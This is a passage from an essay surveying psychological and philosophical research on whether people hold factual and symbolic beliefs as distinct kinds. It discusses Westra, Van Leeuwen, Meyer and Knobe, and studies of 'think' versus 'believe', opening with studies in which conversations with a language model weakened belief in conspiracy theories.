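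Attitudes to a group can change along with a belief about it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 people who believed such theories. After talking to a language model, the participants believed the theories less, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. For these people, the conspiracy theory may have been a cause of their hostility and not just a way to express it. The study does not show whether they also felt less attached to people who shared that hostility.

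A stronger test would measure what people say to their own side afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues partly did this by asking participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory they had discussed. Arguments against the theory greatly improved the posts, while arguments for it had little effect. But these were mock posts, so participants did not risk losing friends over them.

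## Two kinds of belief or one scale?

Conversations with a language model weakened belief in a conspiracy theory least among people who considered the theory very important. Beliefs central to a person's identity may be a separate kind, or importance may vary by degree, as confidence does.

Much of the research on whether there are two kinds of belief asks people how they think about beliefs, and their answers may not show how belief works in the mind. English speakers say that an open door lets the cold in, as though cold were a substance, but physicists describe hot and cold air with a single quantity, temperature. People could likewise think of factual and symbolic beliefs as two kinds when they differ only in degree.

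Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) accept this in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*. But they argue that people attribute beliefs to one another in order to predict behaviour, so if people regularly distinguish two kinds of belief, the difference is probably real.

### Westra's two concepts

Westra's claim is only about how people think about belief. He argues that they have an epistemic concept, for tracking what others take to be true, and a symbolic concept, for tracking others' social identities.

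The epistemic concept of belief is good for predicting behaviour. An onlooker can work out where Sally will look by imagining wanting the marble and thinking it is in the basket. This method fails with Pizzagate, because someone who imagined believing it would wrongly expect many rescue attempts. Knowing George's symbolic beliefs still helps us predict that he goes to Trump rallies, and perhaps what he thinks of the Covid vaccine. Westra compares this to knowing someone's character. If we know a colleague is an extravert, we can't say what she will do this evening, but we can guess that she would enjoy a party.

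Westra thinks the symbolic concept mainly serves to enforce norms. Saying the right things makes a person look like a loyal and reliable partner, so people have a reason to say them even if they won't live up to them. Listeners protect themselves by holding speakers to what they have said. If an athlete condemns performance-enhancing drugs and then turns out to use them, people call him a hypocrite and think less of him, as well as revising their idea of what he believes. Philosophers call this pressure "mindshaping" because it makes people easier to predict by pushing them to behave as others expect, whereas "mindreading" is just working out what they think.

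People also criticise each other for careless factual beliefs, but Westra answers that those mistakes harm the person who makes them even if nobody criticises them. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would soon have died if he had ignored the evidence around him.

Westra is probably right that people enforce some beliefs, but it is less clear that they need a second concept of belief to do it, just as an employer can require a uniform without having a special concept of clothes. George's friends may think that he has an ordinary belief about who is president, and that a loyal follower ought to have it.

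Westra also argues that people need both concepts whichever theory of the mind is true. Splitters and lumpers agree that some beliefs resist evidence and rarely lead to action, so anyone who expected George to act as consistently as Sally would keep being surprised. This is a good argument, but it weakens the inference Vesga and colleagues want to draw. If people would distinguish two kinds of belief even when only one exists, finding that they do so is little evidence that there are two.

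### Can both people be right?

Heiphetz, Spelke and colleagues (2013), in *The development of reasoning about beliefs*, showed 107 children and 59 adults pictures of pairs of people who disagreed. Some pairs disagreed about a fact, such as whether germs are big or small, and others about religion or a preference, such as which colour is prettiest. The researchers asked participants whether both people could be right or only one. The table shows how often they answered that only one could be.

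| | Facts | Religion | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ages 5–6** | 92% | 72% | 44% |
| **Ages 7–10** | 88% | 47% | 10% |
| **Adults** | 80% | 34% | 10% |

People of every age placed religion between facts and preferences. The type of belief had a large effect, accounting for over half of the variation in answers that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.56).

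In some of the religious disagreements, however, both views could be true. For example, one person thought that some people go to heaven after they die, and the other thought that some people come back to Earth as different creatures. Adults also said that both people could be right in 20% of the factual disagreements, which included whether the first American president was George Washington or Harry Potter. So some answers probably reflect politeness or a loose reading of the question.

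A second experiment avoids some of these problems. It used an invented planet called Tamsena, where one person thought all the invisible spirits lived underground and another thought they all lived in treetops. Across all ages, participants said that only one person could be right in 52% of answers about religion, compared with 75% for facts and 20% for preferences. They knew nothing about Tamsena, so they were not just relying on how sure they were about who was right.

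But the subject matter still differed. A visitor to Tamsena could count its mountains, but nobody could see where an invisible spirit lived. Someone who says that both people "can" be right about the spirits may only mean that nobody can rule out either view. That would fit Sommer's view that the difference lies in where the evidence is.

### "Think" and "believe"

Westra suggests replacing "believe" with "think" on progressive households' lawn signs. "In this house, we think Black lives matter" sounds half-hearted. Several studies have examined whether people use the two verbs for different attitudes.

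In *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen began by searching more than 520 million words of American speech and writing for words that appear soon after "think" or "believe" more often than chance would predict. Of the 113 such words for "believe", 14 were plainly religious, including "God", "miracles" and "reincarnation". None of the words for "think" were plainly religious.

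This could just reflect the subjects people discuss with each verb, so they also ran an experiment that kept the content of the belief the same. In one pair of stories, Kerry refuses aspirin because it has never helped her headaches, and Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine does not. Participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. Across several such pairs, they chose "believes" 74% of the time in the religious stories and 38% in the others.

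*To Believe Is Not to Think* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2021) reports similar tests in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the nearest equivalents of "think" and "believe" in each language. In one test, 344 people completed 25 sentences, some religious and some factual. In all five countries, people preferred "believe" more for the religious sentences than for the factual ones. The coefficient for this difference was 0.20 overall, ranging from 0.09 in Ghana to 0.27 in Thailand. In another test, 388 people filled the gap in their own words, and the same pattern appeared in all five countries.

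When 328 people read paired stories like Kerry's and Terry's, the coefficient was only 0.10, which suggests much of the earlier difference came from the content. In rural Ghana it was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that Ghanaians may take a more matter-of-fact attitude to the supernatural, because they talk about it often. If so, religious credence is less typical of religion in some places than in others.

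People didn't seem to use "believe" simply to mark doubt. They used it no more for obscure facts than for famous ones. They also weren't using it to mark disagreement, since participants in Ghana and Vanuatu, who were mostly devout Christians, used it even more for Christian claims than for Buddhist ones.

But people could also choose "believe" out of habit. English speakers say "a flock of sheep" and "a herd of cows", though sheep and cows gather in much the same way. If "believe" usually appears near "God" and "church", people reading a story about a church may think of the word regardless of what attitude they think Terry has. Heiphetz and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their findings about language without accepting that there are two kinds of belief.

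Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, whose 2015 study Westra discusses, explain the two verbs differently. They distinguish thin belief, which is taking something to be true, from thick belief, which adds an emotion or commitment, such as being glad that it is true or campaigning for it. The parents of Karen, one of their characters, taught her that the Sun goes round the Earth. She can give the right answers in her physics class, but remains ambivalent. Participants often said that people like Karen knew something without believing it. They were less likely to deny the belief when asked whether she thought so "on some level".

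On this view, a thick belief is a thin belief with something added, so anyone who holds one still takes its content to be true. Westra sees a tension between this view and the experiments on disagreement, because people who say that both sides of a religious dispute can be right don't seem to think that religious beliefs aim at truth.

### The same belief for different reasons

Vesga and colleagues looked for differences beyond religion in three studies with 1,843 American adults. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a humanitarian organisation. Some participants read that Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and that strong evidence would convince him. Others read that he doubts it out of loyalty and would have trouble accepting even strong evidence. In both versions, Adam believes that John did not steal. Three other pairs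 of stories involved religious faith, a teacher's hopes for her students, and a person's wish to be true to herself.

Participants who read that a belief served a purpose such as loyalty had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks". They had about 2.7 times the odds of saying that the character "decided to believe" it rather than decided "whether to believe" it. They had about 1.7 times the odds of treating the belief as all-or-nothing instead of giving it a probability. These differences are moderate. For example, if 60% chose "believes" for the evidence-based version, multiplying the odds by 2.4 would raise the figure to 78%. Participants thought the characters were about equally certain in both versions, so they were not just distinguishing strong beliefs from weak ones.

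In the second study, participants compared two people who expressed the same view in different words. For example, Alex said "I believe that there is alien life on Earth", while Blaine said "I think that there is alien life on Earth". Participants guessed that Blaine was more likely to change his mind if the evidence contradicted him. On a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine), the average was about 1.5 after the researchers adjusted for how certain each man seemed. It was only about 0.4 when participants were asked who cared more about having accurate beliefs.

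In the third study, participants judged which of the two people was more likely to have done something. Some acts would be pointless if the belief were false, such as giving $1,000 anonymously to research on threats from aliens. Others were public displays, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants linked the people who said "think", gave a probability or had decided "whether" to believe more strongly to the first kind of act than to the second, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the same scale. But they still thought people like Alex were more likely to have done both kinds, so they did not expect someone who says "I believe" to stop acting on the belief when nobody is watching. Vesga and colleagues attribute this to Alex's greater apparent certainty.

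These results show that people care about how someone holds a belief as well as what it is. But participants may think Adam has an ordinary belief that loyalty is biasing. Vesga and colleagues reply that people often consider loyalty a good reason for a belief, not a distortion. That doesn't rule out bias, because people can approve of a bias. We may like a father for overrating his daughter's singing without thinking his opinion is a special kind of opinion. Vesga and colleagues say their studies were not designed to rule out the bias explanation, and they are open to the idea that people place beliefs along a continuum.

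### What people say about their own beliefs

In one study from *Dimensions of Identity-Representing Belief* (Meyer and Knobe, 2025), 295 people each shared a belief about anything except themselves and answered nine questions about it. Some questions were about identity, such as how important the belief was to them and to their reputation. Others were about features that theorists expect symbolic beliefs to have, such as resisting evidence and sounding better with "believe" than with "think".

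Meyer and Knobe used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and those who do well in French tend to do well in German, but marks in mathematics are only weakly related to marks in languages. Factor analysis would summarise the marks with two factors, which we might call mathematical and linguistic ability. Each subject has a "loading" on each factor, a number usually between −1 and 1 that measures how closely marks in that subject follow the factor.

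If symbolic belief is a set of features that occur together, all nine questions should load on the same factor. Eight did, with loadings that included 0.75 for importance, 0.71 for identity and 0.39 for preferring the word "believe". The ninth, resistance to evidence, had a loading of 0.14, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Meyer and Knobe's preplanned test favoured splitting the eight questions between two factors, but these were closely related, and resistance to evidence did not belong to either.

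Another study, with 287 people, added seven questions about whether the belief was subjective, such as whether there was any fact of the matter. These questions formed a separate factor, which also included resistance to evidence. The identity and subjectivity factors had a correlation of 0.08, so how closely a belief was tied to someone's identity explained less than 1% of the variation in how subjective it was. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2, but is probably not much higher.

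A belief can be central to someone's identity while they still hold it as a claim about facts. One participant offered "Global warming is human-caused", which scored high on identity and low on subjectivity. "Silver is more beautiful than gold" scored low on identity and high on subjectivity. Meyer and Knobe compare beliefs to winter coats, which can be both warm and stylish. This fits the idea of thick belief, in which a person takes something as true and is also committed to it.

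It fits less well with Van Leeuwen's suggestion, repeated in *The wide angle* (2026), that people have religious credences about climate change. Climate change could become an identity marker while people on both sides still treat it as a question of fact.

### Certainty and attachment

Van Leeuwen had already distinguished identity centrality from confidence. In *Two Concepts of Belief Strength* (2022), he imagines Johan, a young Afrikaner who often tells people that his late father opposed apartheid. Johan has little evidence for this and sometimes suspects that his father made it up. Johan is quite certain that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople, but this fact doesn't matter to him.

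Van Leeuwen finds real examples in the Vineyard, an evangelical movement whose members try to hear God's voice. They joke that a feeling might have come from God or from the pizza they had for lunch. One member said, "I don't believe it. But I'm sticking with it."

Many surveys cannot separate factual belief from symbolic belief. If a questionnaire asks people to rate "Jesus Christ was the divine Son of God" from −3 to +3, someone who is certain of it will choose +3, and so may someone who has doubts but could not imagine giving up her faith.

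Van Leeuwen expects confidence to rise and fall with evidence. He expects identity centrality to depend more on social pressure, and to end when a person's values conflict with the group's. Meyer and Knobe did not measure confidence directly, but their results support treating a belief's importance to identity as a separate feature. They do not support the further idea that this importance comes with resistance to evidence, as it does in religious credence. Johan's case can also be explained without a second kind of attitude. He may be unsure of an ordinary belief and repeat it because he wants people to think well of his family.

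### One hump or two?

Meyer and Knobe also checked whether beliefs fell into two groups. If they did, a plot of the scores would show two separate humps, as a plot of the heights of adults and toddlers would. The identity scores and the subjectivity scores each formed a single hump, so Meyer and Knobe conclude that both are matters of degree.

Two kinds of belief could still produce a single hump, just as men's and women's heights can when plotted together, because they overlap so much. The choice of beliefs may also have hidden a gap between the two kinds. Westra remarks that philosophers asked for one of their beliefs will say something like "the cat is on the mat", while other people will mention religion, politics or morality. If few participants offered a belief as plain as Sally's, the studies were mostly comparing opinions with each other.

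Self-ratings are a more serious problem. People can probably say how important a belief is to them, but they may misjudge how they would respond to evidence, as Meyer and Knobe accept. A committed believer can sincerely promise to change her mind if good evidence appears, because she is sure it never will. The chatbot experiment, which measured actual changes in belief, suggests that beliefs central to people's identity may resist evidence more than those people realise.

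*Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023) compared religious and scientific beliefs held with equal confidence, and found differences in personal importance, openness to revision and perceived objectivity. This seems to contradict Meyer and Knobe, but these features could differ together between religion and science and still be almost unrelated across beliefs in general, which include many important convictions about matters of fact. Metz and colleagues also found that a belief's subject matter did not always determine how people held it. People who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines often held that view much as others hold religious beliefs, while "There is no God" looked more like a scientific belief.

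*Varieties of Ignorance* (Davoodi and Lombrozo, 2022) relied less on people's predictions about themselves and measured their confidence before and after they learned that an expert claimed not to know something relevant to their belief. Confidence in scientific beliefs fell further than confidence in religious ones. We would expect this if religious belief were a separate attitude that responds less to evidence. But people expect scientists to be able to explain things, and many religions teach that God is mysterious. An expert's ignorance may therefore be stronger evidence against a scientific belief than against a religious one, even if both beliefs are of the same kind.
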